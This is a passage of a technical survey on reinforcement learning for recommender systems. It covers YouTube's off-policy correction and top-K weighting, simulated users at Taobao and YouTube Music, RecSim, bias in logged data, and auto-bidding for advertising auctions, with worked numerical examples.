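$$\omega_t = \frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t)}{d^{\pi_0}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\pi_0(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

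The left-hand ratio corrects for how often the new policy would have brought a user into this situation, the middle ratio corrects for how likely it would have been to pick this video, and the product corrects for all the later picks that contributed to the reward. Multiplying so many ratios makes the weight too variable to be very useful, as it does when evaluating a policy over a long sequence.

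Chen and colleagues keep only the middle ratio, which is known as a first-order approximation:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

with the sum running over the choices in the log. The estimate is much steadier but slightly biased. It gives a video credit for whatever followed when the older policies chose the next videos, although the new policy might have chosen quite different ones. In effect, it answers a narrower question, which is what to show now if the old system takes over again afterwards.

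A theorem that Chen and colleagues cite limits the error from the approximation when the new policy chooses much as the old one did. This is only moderately reassuring for YouTube, since Chen and colleagues had rejected cautious updates because the policy needed to change a lot.

The formula also requires $\pi_0$, which nobody had recorded. The log came from several recommenders, many of them outside the team's control. Some always chose the same video in the same situation, so their recorded probabilities would have been 0 or 1. The team therefore estimated the mixture by adding a second output to the network. This output uses the same summary of the user to predict which video the older recommenders would show. If one recommender always shows video A to a certain kind of user and another always shows video B, the second output learns roughly how often each video appears for such users.

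Training the second output doesn't change the summary of the user, which keeps the estimate from distorting the policy. The second output trains on every recommendation in the sequence, including those that earned no reward, because leaving them out would bias its probabilities. The policy trains only on recommendations that earned some reward, since the others contribute nothing to its gradient. Using separate networks for the policy and the estimate required more computation and didn't improve results.

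*A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (2023) criticises this reliance on an estimated policy because the correction can only be as accurate as the estimate. It also objects that the weights have high variance and remain biased when the older policies didn't show some items.

### Ten items with known rewards

Chen and colleagues illustrate the correction with ten items whose rewards are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The old policy favours the worst of them. It shows item $i$ with probability $(11 - i)/55$, so the worst item appears in 18.2% of showings and the best in only 1.8%. Its average reward is

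$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} i \times \frac{11 - i}{55} = \frac{220}{55} = 4$$

Without the correction, training on this log increases the average of $r \log \pi$ over the old policy's showings. That average is largest when each item's probability is proportional to its reward times how often the old policy showed it, or $i(11 - i)/220$. The best item's probability rises to 4.5%, the same as the worst item's. Items 5 and 6 have the highest probability, 13.6% each, because they combine a middling reward with a middling number of showings. The new policy earns 5.5 on average, compared with 4 for the old policy and 10 for always showing the best item.

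The correction weights each appearance of an item in the log by $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$. Because the item appears with probability $\pi_0$, the old probabilities cancel, and on average the item has the same influence as if the new policy had been choosing all along. Training then settles on item 10 and earns 10. Chen and colleagues write that this happens however the data were collected, but the support condition still applies, so if the old policy had never shown item 10, training would settle on item 9.

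### Why the weights need a cap

The rewards are certain in the ten-item example, but not on YouTube. Suppose the older recommenders would show a video to a certain kind of viewer once in 10,000 times and the new policy would show it once in 100, so the weight is 100. If the only such viewer in the log left the video running while she cooked dinner, the update multiplies the reward from her watch time by 100. This raises the video's probability further and makes the next weight even larger.

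YouTube's remedy was to cap every weight at $c = e^3$, or about 20. The dinner then counts 20 times. The cap causes some bias against videos that the older policies rarely showed, because those have the largest weights. In the ten-item example, a cap of 20 would stop the policy from settling on item 10, the best item. The policy would show item 10 about 40% of the time and item 9 about 60%, for an average reward of 9.4. A higher cap would do better there, but only because that example has no randomness.

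The team also tried dividing the weights by their total and penalising the policy for straying from the old one, but neither improved on the cap. A later alternative subtracts a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. With importance weights, the constant's effects on the gradient cancel out on average, so a well-chosen baseline makes individual estimates less noisy without the bias that a cap adds. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a simple formula for the baseline that minimises the gradient's variance, and uses a simulated recommender for its experiments.

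### Filling a page

A policy that puts all its probability on the single best video is a poor fit for a page of recommendations. The obvious fix is to learn which set of videos works best, but the number of possible sets drawn from millions of videos is far too large. Chen and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining that the system fills the page with $K$ independent draws from the policy and removes duplicates. A video with probability $\pi$ then appears on the page with probability

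$$\alpha = 1 - (1 - \pi)^K$$

Training for a place on the page means replacing $\pi_\theta$ with $\alpha$ in the weighted gradient. By the chain rule, the only effect is to multiply each update by the rate at which $\alpha$ changes with $\pi$:

$$\lambda_K = \frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial \pi} = K(1 - \pi)^{K-1}$$

YouTube used $K = 16$, which gives these values:

| Probability of the video in one draw | Chance that it appears on the page | Multiplier |
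|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.08 |

The multiplier makes the push for a good video almost 14 times as strong when the video has a 1% probability. It falls below 1 at a probability of about 17%. At 30%, the video is already nearly certain to appear, and the push almost vanishes, which leaves probability for other videos.

In a second simulation, one item was worth 10, another 9 and the remaining eight 1 each, and the old policy showed all ten equally often. The standard correction put nearly all its probability on the item worth 10. The top-K correction with $K = 2$ also gave a large share to the item worth 9, and Rawat estimates from the published chart that the split was roughly 60 to 40. With that split, two draws would total about 14 on average, counting each item once, compared with about 10 under the standard correction, which would nearly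 always draw the same item twice.

The simplification assumes that at most one video on the page earns any reward, and that a video's value does not depend on what appears beside it. Neither assumption is quite true, since someone may watch two of the videos, and three near-identical football clips are worth less when shown together. The multiplier allows for more than one good video but does nothing to make them different from one another.

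### Exploration close to the top

Chen and colleagues allowed one kind of exploration, called Boltzmann exploration. The system passed on the few most probable videos as usual, but filled the rest of the $K$ places by drawing videos at random according to their probabilities. Computing a probability for every video at each request would have been too slow, so the system chose both groups from a shortlist much longer than $K$. This gave videos that the policy rated slightly too low a chance of being passed on, while excluding those that barely matched the viewer.

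With the temperature at 1, serving these random draws made no statistically significant difference to how long people watched. That test measured only the harm from exploring, because the policy in both groups had the same training. To measure the benefit of training on exploratory data, the team divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The 90% group and one 5% group got deterministic recommendations from a model trained on data from those two groups. The other 5% group got random draws from a model trained on its own data and the 90% group's data. Both models therefore had the same amount of training data, but only the second model's data included the results of exploration.

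Viewing time rose by 0.07% in the exploring group, a statistically significant gain of about two and a half seconds per hour. Exploration supplied at most about a nineteenth of that model's data. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain once every user contributed, but they did not report one. Their design could also miss benefits that take longer to appear. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) studied one of the largest short-video platforms over three months and found that exploration gave new and little-watched videos more exposure, which changed the mix of videos people could discover and improved their experience in the long run. In YouTube's experiment, both groups drew on the same catalogue, so a video discovered through one group's exploration could spread to the other.

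### The live tests

All the tests ran for several days, and each model kept training on new events with a delay of less than 24 hours. Both groups in each test had the same reward. A recommendation that nobody clicked earned zero, other reactions earned amounts that YouTube did not publish, and the long-term reward was the total over the following 4 to 10 hours. Each improvement went into production before the next test, whose training data came from the updated system, so the results can't simply be added up.

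After exploration, the standard correction was the next change tested on live users. The control model weighted its examples by reward alone, while the new model also used the importance weights. The new model clearly departed from the policy that had produced its data, and the share of its picks from outside the control model's top ranks nearly tripled. The number of videos people viewed rose by 0.53%, but viewing time did not change significantly.

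Chen and colleagues take the extra views as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. That is possible, but watching more videos in the same amount of time also means spending less time on each, which could equally come from people abandoning videos that disappointed them. Such figures can easily be read either way. When the top-K correction replaced the standard one, Chen and colleagues again reported an improvement, although the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16% while viewing time rose by 0.85%, about half a minute per hour.

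With the top-K correction in production, the team tested different values of $K$. Over five days, $K = 1$ (the standard correction) reduced viewing time by 0.66% relative to $K = 16$, and $K = 2$ reduced it by 0.35%. $K = 32$ did about as well as $K = 16$, and a follow-up test found a small gain of 0.15% for $K = 8$, so the exact value matters little once it is large enough. The loss at $K = 1$ is the more convincing evidence for the multiplier, because removing it from a later version of the system reduced viewing time by roughly as much as adding it had originally increased it.

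Raising the cap from $e^3$ (about 20) to $e^5$ (about 148) reduced viewing time by 0.52%, more than half the size of the gain from the top-K correction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned too much from a few recommendations that happened to do well.

None of these tests shows that planning ahead helped. Rawat points out that YouTube never compared its long-term reward with an immediate one, and that the simulations had no user state for recommendations to change. The gains could have come entirely from correcting for bias in the log and filling the page better, which would also have helped a contextual bandit. Chen and colleagues set out to improve "long term satisfaction", but the reward window covers only the rest of an evening, not whether the viewer comes back next week.

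### Counting more than one choice

YouTube's approximation ignores every later choice. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* multiplies the ratio for the current choice by the ratios for up to nine later choices in the same session. YouTube's formula is the special case that uses only the current choice's ratio.

Suppose an old music recommender played a track by an unfamiliar singer, then two of the listener's favourites, each of which earned a "like". The new policy would be only half as likely to play each favourite at that point. With one factor, the singer's track gets full credit for both likes, but with three it gets a quarter of the credit, because the new policy would probably not have produced that sequence. The method still doesn't correct for the choices before the current one, so it ignores whether the new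 policy would have reached this point.

The experiments used a public log of five billion interactions with music. A like earned 1 point and listening to a whole track earned 0.1, with a discount of 0.9 per track. The doubly robust estimate of the average reward per session was 0.6250 with one factor, 0.6306 with ten and 0.6295 with fifteen. The improvement from one factor to ten is about 0.9%, and the published figures have no margins of error. Leaving out the weights gave 0.6130, so most of the benefit came from the first factor, the single ratio that YouTube already used.

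The best cap was 0.5, a much more cautious correction than YouTube's cap of about 20, which let one record count up to 20 times. Training began from a copy of the estimated old policy, so every weight started at 1 and was cut to 0.5. Since the method divides by the total of the weights, only their relative sizes matter. A cap of 0.5 can therefore reduce the influence of choices that the new policy has moved away from, but it can't give extra influence to tracks that the old policy rarely chose. The doubly robust estimate was the same for caps of 0.5 and 10, while the other two estimates favoured 0.5.

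Those estimates also differ on whether the new policy is better than the old one. In the held-out week, the old policy actually earned 0.5855 per session. The estimate for the new policy is 1.4677 with importance weighting (two and a half times as high), 0.5395 with the direct method (8% lower) and 0.6306 with the doubly robust method (8% higher). The direct method's figure may be low simply because its model underestimates how well listeners would respond. The new policy scores higher than the models trained to predict choices on all three estimates, but a platform deciding whether to replace its current system would need an A/B test. The researchers accept that offline evaluation can't fully replace one and plan to compare their estimates with live results on a short-video platform.

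### Is this offline learning?

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call learning "offline" only if the dataset never changes, and "off-policy" if each new policy adds records to it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction, and *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a dataset that expands during training a "growing batch". The music experiments are offline in the strict sense, but YouTube's system is not, although it learned from logs.

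During an A/B test, the test groups were small, so almost all of the new model's training data came from the control model's recommendations, and the new model had little chance to learn from its own mistakes. Once it went into production, it began to supply much of the log itself, so its recommendations on one day helped train the next day's version. This was a slow form of live learning, with a delay of hours instead of seconds, and other recommenders still contributed to the log.

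Facebook ran a similar cycle for push notifications. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a policy that decided whether to send or drop each notification. It first trained on logs from an older system that didn't use reinforcement learning, then went live for a fraction of traffic and retrained every day on data it had generated itself. In the A/B test, it matched the old system at first and soon outperformed it. They report that results generally improve as a policy moves to its own data. But the published comparison didn't include a policy that kept training on the old logs, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the policy's own data rather than from more training.

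The ten-item example shows why fresh logs could help so much. Suppose the uncorrected policy, which earned 5.5, makes the next log, and a new policy trains on it, also without correction. The new policy earns 6.6, the next earns 7.3, and the ninth policy in the series passes 9. Each round multiplies an item's probability by its reward before rescaling, so the best item's probability gradually approaches 1, even without importance weights.

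The better video catches up slowly when rewards are close. If it is worth 1% more than another video but starts with a tenth as many showings, catching up takes more than 230 rounds. At one round a day that is over seven months, and YouTube viewers might have lost interest in both videos by then. Importance weights would correct for the difference in showings within a single round, provided the log contained enough showings of the better video. The correction is therefore still useful when the log is refreshed, and its errors are less serious. The first-order approximation assumes that the old policy will choose the next videos, which is closer to the truth when the old policy is yesterday's version of the new one.

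Because the log was refreshed, training did involve trying out a series of imperfect policies on viewers. If a new version overrated some kind of video, people saw too much of it until their reactions reached the training data, normally within a day. A fixed log would have left the error in place indefinitely. But fresh data could correct only mistakes that lowered the reward within 10 hours, so a policy that got people to watch all evening but made them less likely to return the following month would have kept its high score.

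## Taobao and YouTube Music: simulated users built from platform data

Although Chen and colleagues ruled out simulation for YouTube's video recommender, Taobao and YouTube Music built simulators from their own records, each for a narrower task. Taobao, Alibaba's online shopping site, used artificial customers to train a policy for ranking search results, then ran the policy on real customers. YouTube Music used artificial listeners to compare ways of asking new users which artists they like.

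### Search on Taobao

When a customer searches Taobao, the search engine displays a page of ranked goods, and the customer buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The engine's action is a short list of weights that set how much features such as price or past sales count in the ranking, rather than a selection of individual goods. The version of the simulator that the team released to other researchers uses 27 weights, a far smaller choice than picking one video out of millions.

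The problem also involves less planning than it might seem to. When a customer turns the page, the engine's state stays the same, and when she buys or leaves, the simulator draws a new customer. A ranking can therefore keep her browsing, but it can't change what she wants or whether she comes back next week. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2020) similarly criticizes the released version because the engine's actions don't affect the user's next round.

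Before building the simulator, the team ran a random ranking policy on real customers in one bucket of a live A/B test and collected about 400 million records. In the version published in 2019, Shi and colleagues describe training in the simulator as having "zero physical sampling cost". This description applies only to the training, because collecting the simulator's data required showing random rankings to real shoppers. The platform did this exploration once, in advance, as Yahoo did with its random bucket.

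### Generating customers

Virtual Taobao first generates artificial customers, each with a profile and a search request. It uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into customers, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

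In practice, an ordinary network of this sort tended to produce the most common customers over and over. Each one looked real, but the population as a whole did not. Shi and colleagues therefore added two terms to what the generator maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(G(z)) + \alpha H(V(G(z))) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(V(G(z)) \,\|\, V(x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $D(G(z))$ is the discriminator's score for a generated customer and $V$ is the customer's type. The entropy $H$ is high when the generator produces many types in similar numbers, and the KL divergence measures how much its mix of types differs from the real mix. The team set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1.

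Suppose 60% of real customers are bargain hunters, 30% are regular shoppers and 10% are big spenders. A generator that makes only bargain hunters has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.51, so its total, entropy minus divergence, is −0.51. One that matches the real mix has an entropy of 0.90 and a divergence of 0, for a total of 0.90. But the highest possible total comes from a flatter mix of about 47%, 33% and 19%, which has nearly twice as many big spenders as the real site, so the discriminator has to move the generator back toward the real mix.

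### Learning how customers behave

The simplest way to imitate customers is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict each logged action from the situation the customer was in. Small errors accumulate, because one wrong step puts the simulated customer in a situation that is rarer in the log, where the next prediction is worse. The model also learns how customers react to the old search engine, while the simulator is meant for testing new ones.

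Shi and colleagues instead trained imitation customers together with an imitation search engine, a method they call multi-agent adversarial imitation learning:

1. Draw a customer and her request from the generator.
2. Let the imitation engine choose ranking weights and the imitation customer respond, until the session ends.
3. Train a discriminator to tell a batch of these sessions from real ones.
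4. Use reinforcement learning to adjust both imitation policies, with more reward for sessions that the discriminator scores as real.
5. Repeat many times, then keep the customers and discard the imitation engine.

Only after this does the real task begin, in which a new search policy learns to sell to the finished customers.

The simulated customers are trained with a changing engine in the hope that they will react sensibly to an unfamiliar one. But the discriminator can compare simulated sessions only with sessions in the log. If no real customer ever saw a certain kind of ranking, the log can't be used to check how simulated customers react to it.

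### Limiting the search policy

Shi and colleagues found that the simulator matched the real site better when the new policy resembled the historical one. A policy that hardly differs from the old one can't improve on it much, but a powerful learning algorithm could move so far from the old policy that it does well with simulated customers and badly with real ones.

They wanted a method that would work even if nobody knew which policy had produced the log, so they could not penalise distance from that policy directly. They noticed that most logged actions had a small norm, which is the overall size of the list of weights, and reduced the reward for actions with a larger one:

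$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho \max\{\|a\| - \mu,\ 0\}}$$

With the paper's settings of $\rho = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, an action with a norm of 0.01 keeps its full reward, one with a norm of 0.51 keeps two thirds, and one with a norm of 1.01 keeps half. The last action therefore has to lead to twice as many sales to match an unpenalized one. The penalty is a rough substitute for measuring how far an action is from those in the log, because it misses unusual combinations of small weights.

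### Realism checks and sales

To check the simulator, the team generated a million customers and compared them with real ones on three attributes, including type of request and spending power, and on how often each group bought something. They also split one day's records into 12 periods, built a simulator from each and ran the random policy in all 12. The simulated purchase rate followed the real one through the day.

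None of these checks involved a new policy. They show that the simulator can reproduce the conditions it learned from, which is necessary, but they give little evidence of how customers would respond to a better ranking.

The team also tested how quickly the simulator goes out of date. They trained a search policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then ran it in simulators built from data a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. A policy trained on behaviour-cloned customers lost its advantage faster and did worse than random after a month. The later simulators all used the team's own adversarial method, which may have favoured the policy trained on customers simulated the same way.

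The live tests are better evidence. Shi and colleagues compared the search policy with two supervised models trained on the same records. One learned to reproduce the ranking weights that had preceded purchases. The other also learned to avoid weights that had not been followed by a purchase, and its training penalized large weights. Real customers bought something on 9.6% and 9.8% of pages under the supervised models and on 10.1% under the policy from the simulator, relative improvements of about 5% and 3%. Revenue rose by more than 2%.

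The team published no margins of error, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference on a site of Taobao's size. If pages were independent, a difference of 0.3 percentage points would be statistically significant with roughly 80,000 pages in each group. The baselines were weak, however. If some purchases followed a high weight on price and others a low one, the first model learns a weight in between, whether or not that weight leads to sales. Shi and colleagues did not report a comparison with Taobao's normal search engine. They also did not train a policy directly on the random log with importance weights, so the results don't show that the simulator was necessary.

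Researchers without their own platform now test algorithms on the released simulator. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2022) calls this "online" evaluation, although all the customers are simulated.

### One chance to question a new listener

When people join YouTube Music, the app shows them a scrolling list of artists. They select the ones they like and press "Done" when they want to stop. A policy decides which artists to show next, based on their selections so far. If it shows too many similar or unfamiliar names, a new user may give up before providing any useful information, and the service can't repeat the process for that user with a better policy. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built a simulator so that fewer people would go through onboarding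 with a poor experimental policy.

The user model has two parts. The first generates a simulated user with a country, a device type and a set of musical tastes. New users have no listening history to show their tastes, so the team used data from people who had gone through an earlier version of onboarding, and listed the artists each person played most in their first weeks on the service. A recurrent neural network learned to generate similar lists, one artist at a time.

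The second part, another recurrent network, generates the person's behaviour. It uses her tastes and what has happened so far to predict whether she selects or skips the next artist and whether she continues or stops. Both parts learned by fitting the logs, without the adversarial training that Taobao used.

People who gave up on the service left little or no listening record, so the simulated population may underrepresent those whom a bad set of questions would drive away. The early recommendations also depended on what people selected during onboarding, so their listening partly reflected those selections as well as their taste. Hsu and colleagues expect this effect to fade over a longer period as people search for music themselves. They simulated only mobile users because they assume that users look at artists one at a time and never scroll back, which is less realistic on a large screen.

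The artificial listeners then used the production system through test accounts. Many components besides the onboarding policy affect what a person sees, and testing the policy in isolation would miss their effects. A separate store held the artificial listeners' data so that their selections would not influence recommendations to real people.

### Predictions for a policy that users had not met

A user model is counterfactually robust if its predictions remain accurate under a policy other than those that produced its training data. A model can fit the old logs well and still lack this robustness. If the old policy always showed famous artists first, for example, the model could learn that people nearly always select the first artist, and it would then overestimate how well a new policy that showed obscure artists first would perform. Hsu and colleagues say robustness is plausible if the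 training data are varied enough and the new policy is not radically different from the old ones.

They tested this on a policy that prioritized the artists a user was most likely to select. The user model had been trained only on data from the previous policy. The table shows the estimated change from the previous policy, with 95% confidence intervals, for one country and one device type.

| Source of the estimate | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
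|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

On both measures, the simulation came closer than the live experiment to the results after launch. That is impressive for a model built without data from the new policy in use, although the change in selections could be zero in all three rows. The launch figures come from comparing users before and after the change, which is valid only if nothing else about them changed.

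The simulation's narrower intervals can mislead because they account for random variation between artificial users but not for the possibility that the user model is wrong. The team could make the intervals as narrow as it liked by generating more users. Hsu and colleagues recognise this problem and call for estimates of both kinds of uncertainty.

Next they used the simulator to choose policies, picking the best of three new models for predicting selections. The chosen model had an estimated gain in selection rate of 1.15%. A live experiment then measured a gain of 2.06%, and YouTube Music launched the model.

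They also tuned a policy that balanced likely selections against coverage, meaning how much of the musical range the questions explored. The existing weight on coverage was 0.1, and the team simulated nine alternatives. It took the two most promising, 0.05 and 0.2, into a large live test, along with 0.001, which had made almost no difference to selections in the simulation. The changes relative to the existing weight were:

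| Weight on coverage | Selected, simulated | Selected, live | Shown, simulated | Shown, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% | +0.75% | −0.29% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% | +0.47% | −0.29% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% | +0.50% | +0.30% |

The simulation ranked the three policies by artists selected in the same order as the live test. When Hsu and colleagues split the live test into three shorter periods, only one period produced that order. They take this as a sign that a large simulation can rank policies better than a small live experiment.

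The evidence for that is thin. Three policies can be ordered in only six ways, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The live results for 0.05 and 0.2 differ by 0.04 percentage points, and each has a margin of error of more than a point, so the live order is also uncertain. For artists shown, 0.001 ranked highest in the simulation, but 0.2 ranked highest in the live test. Hsu and colleagues report that none of the shorter periods reproduced the live order for artists shown either, but in their own averages 0.2 ranked first in two of the three.

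### A simulator for testing algorithms

RecSim, a software platform from Google, lets a researcher compare algorithms under chosen assumptions about what users want, how they choose from a list and how each item changes their state. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) write in *RECSIM* that they do not expect anyone to deploy the policies learned on the platform.

In one example, simulated users have hidden interests in various topics, and the algorithms are compared by click rate. When an item's quality mattered about as much as its topic, a greedy policy designed for the average user got a click rate of 9.59%, and UCB, the exploring algorithm from Yahoo's comparison, got 9.76%. When topics mattered more, the rates were 17.56% and 25.17%. Exploration therefore helped far more when users cared a lot about topics, which is useful to know before testing it on real users. The experiment doesn't measure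 how much a real news site's readers care about topics.

In another example, the simulated content ranges from "chocolate", which gets high engagement at once, to "kale", which gets less but slowly makes users more satisfied. One item changes satisfaction so little that the learning algorithm can hardly detect the effect amid the random variation. If the same kind of item is repeated for several steps, the effects add up and become easier to detect. With this change, the algorithm learned policies almost as good as if it could observe satisfaction directly. The researchers had written the benefit of kale into the simulator themselves, so the result shows how an algorithm can learn slow effects but isn't evidence that real users experience them.

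Yu and colleagues object that RecSim's models of users and items are too simple. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) criticises older simulators for relying on preset rules or large amounts of data, and for making it hard to understand why a simulated user acts in a certain way. The last criticism seems to fit Virtual Taobao's neural networks better than RecSim, whose rules can be read. Simplicity is much less of a fault in a simulator for testing algorithms than in one used to decide what real people will see. Ie and colleagues planned to fit models like RecSim's to real logs, and the YouTube Music team later built its user models on RecSim's successor, RecSim NG.

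### Bias inherited from the log

People mostly rate, play or buy things they expect to like, so a simulator that learns from those records tends to produce users who like more items than real people would. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the bias with ratings of 1,000 songs on Yahoo. Five-star ratings made up 24.6% of the total when users chose which songs to rate, but only 2.6% when the songs were picked at random.

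Suppose 100 people would give a song five stars and 900 would give it one star, so its true average is 1.4. If half of the first group rate it but only one in twenty of the second group do, the log contains 50 five-star ratings and 45 one-star ratings, which average 3.1. In the simulator that Huang and colleagues built, a user clicks on anything with a predicted rating above 3. If the model has no data on individual tastes, it would predict 3.1 for everyone, and all the simulated users would click on a song that 90% of people dislike.

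Inverse propensity scoring also corrects this bias, by dividing each rating's weight by the probability that the rating appears in the log. Each fan's rating counts twice and each of the others counts 20 times, so the average becomes $(50 \times 5 \times 2 + 45 \times 1 \times 20)/1{,}000$, which is the true 1.4. Huang and colleagues apply the same weights when they train the model that predicts ratings. On the Yahoo data, this raised the share of correctly predicted clicks and skips from 76.1% to 88.9%.

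They then trained one recommender in a simulator without the correction and another in a simulator with it. The recommender trained without the correction got more clicks during training, but the one trained with it usually did better when both were tested in a third simulator, built from the ratings of random songs. The extra clicks during training had therefore come from simulated users that clicked too readily.

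The correction did not always help. It made no clear difference in a version of the Yahoo test that allowed recommendations only of songs the user had rated in the random sample. In experiments with artificial data, it made the recommender worse over ten recommendations when the log contained little bias, probably because large weights on a few ratings added noise. The method also relies on estimated probabilities, and the support condition still applies. All the final tests were simulations, so none measured real listeners' reactions.

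Taobao's data was logged under a random ranking policy, which avoided one source of bias because the old search engine had not favoured particular goods. YouTube Music's model was trained on data from a policy that did favour some artists, so it had less evidence about those the policy rarely showed.

### How an optimiser finds the errors

A simulator can be right on average and still train a bad policy. Suppose a ranking rule that is common in the log leads to a purchase on 10% of pages, and the simulator predicts this correctly. Unusual rules lead to a purchase on only 8% of pages. The log contains little data on them, so the simulator's prediction for each is 3 percentage points too high or too low, with equal probability.

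An engineer who tries a single unusual rule is equally likely to see a score of 11% or 5%. If she tries ten with independent errors, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will score 11%. A learning algorithm that tries thousands will almost certainly find such a rule and select it over the ordinary one. The simulator predicts that purchases will rise by a tenth, but on the real site they fall by a fifth.

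Training longer makes this worse because the algorithm tries more rules. Adding more simulated customers doesn't help, since they all share the same mistaken reactions. The simulator needs real data on the unusual rules, or the policy has to avoid them.

Taobao's penalty on large actions takes the second approach. If the unusual rules have a norm of 0.51, the penalty reduces their apparent purchase rate from 11% of pages to 7.3%, and the ordinary rule scores higher. But the penalty can also reject a better rule, since an unusual rule that really led to purchases on 14% of pages would have its score reduced to 9.3% and lose as well. On the real site, the policy trained with the penalty always beat the one trained without it, on both the number and the value of goods sold. We would expect this result if the unrestricted policy had been exploiting errors in the simulator.

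YouTube Music ran less of this risk because it used its simulator to choose among a few finished policies. Still, of the nine weights on coverage, the one that scored best in simulation raised selections by 2.35% there and by 0.79% with live users. The margins of error are too wide to tell how much of that gap came from picking the highest score.

### Is it enough to rank policies correctly?

Hsu and colleagues argue that artificial users need only be accurate enough to show which of two algorithms will do better, even if they don't resemble real users in every respect. This is a reasonable defence, and it allows for many errors. If a simulator overstates every purchase rate by a fifth, for example, rates of 10% and 8% become 12% and 9.6%, and the better policy still ranks higher.

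The defence fails when the simulator's errors differ between policies, as they did for the ordinary and unusual rules. The errors are probably similar for policies that resemble each other and the old policy. But these policies also tend to perform almost equally well, so a small remaining error can reverse their ranking. Policies that differ more have larger performance gaps, which are easier to detect, but the simulator is less reliable for them. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how far a new policy departs from the training data before trusting its simulated score, though they note that the right distance measure is hard to choose.

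Some researchers now test simulators directly on their ability to rank. *AlignUSER* (2026) uses 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform to measure how closely the simulated order of results matches the real one. A correct order doesn't show how large the difference is, which a platform needs to know when a new policy is expensive to run. *UserArena* (2026) compared one pair of ranking policies in a live test and in several simulators, including some based on language models. The six simulators with published ratios all ranked the two policies correctly, but they reproduced between 0.4% and 71% of the real difference in click rate.

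A simulator also has to be much more reliable for training a policy than for comparing two finished policies. During training, the algorithm repeatedly compares policies and moves towards whichever scores best, so the simulator has to correctly rank every policy the algorithm might reach. The same applies to the simulated auctions in which advertisers train bidding policies.

A final A/B test will catch a policy that the simulator overrated, though some real users will have been shown it. The test can't catch a policy that the simulator underrated, because that policy never reaches it. YouTube Music tried only three of its nine alternative weights on real listeners, and one of the other six may have been better. Hsu and colleagues consider underrating the more troublesome error in the long run, since development would drift towards policies that the simulator happens to predict well. They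 propose occasional live tests of policies that look worse in simulation.

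## Advertising bids at Alibaba: when logs and simulators disagree with the live auction

Taobao also sells advertising space by auction, and a busy advertiser may enter too many auctions a day for a person to bid in each one. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible by midnight, and an auto-bidding policy places the bids. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) treats one advertiser's day as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the money left, the money spent and the time left. The action is the bid, which the policy could change every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, in the paper's artificial auctions. The reward is the value of the advertising slots won, and spending must stay within the budget.

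Planning matters more here than in Taobao's search problem, because money spent in the morning is not available in the evening. A myopic policy would bid high from the start and might run out of money by mid-morning.

About a million advertisers may compete for one slot, so Taobao narrows them down in stages, as recommenders do with items. A rough first stage passes about a hundred to a more accurate second stage. Each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by the slot's estimated value to that advertiser. The advertiser with the highest score wins and pays the second-highest score.

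### What a bad trial costs

Suppose a shoe shop bids 50 yuan per purchase for an ad slot, and its ad has a 2% chance of leading to a purchase. Its score, the bid multiplied by that chance, is 1.00 yuan, and the next best score is 0.90. A lamp shop whose ad has a 0.5% chance normally bids 40 yuan and scores 0.20. If an experimental policy raises the lamp shop's bid to 190 yuan, its score becomes 0.95. It still loses, but the shoe shop pays 0.95 yuan instead of 0.90. If the policy raises the bid to 400 yuan, the lamp shop wins and pays 1.00 yuan for a 0.5% chance, or 200 yuan per purchase. The shoe shop loses the slot, and the shopper sees an ad that is a quarter as likely to lead to a purchase.

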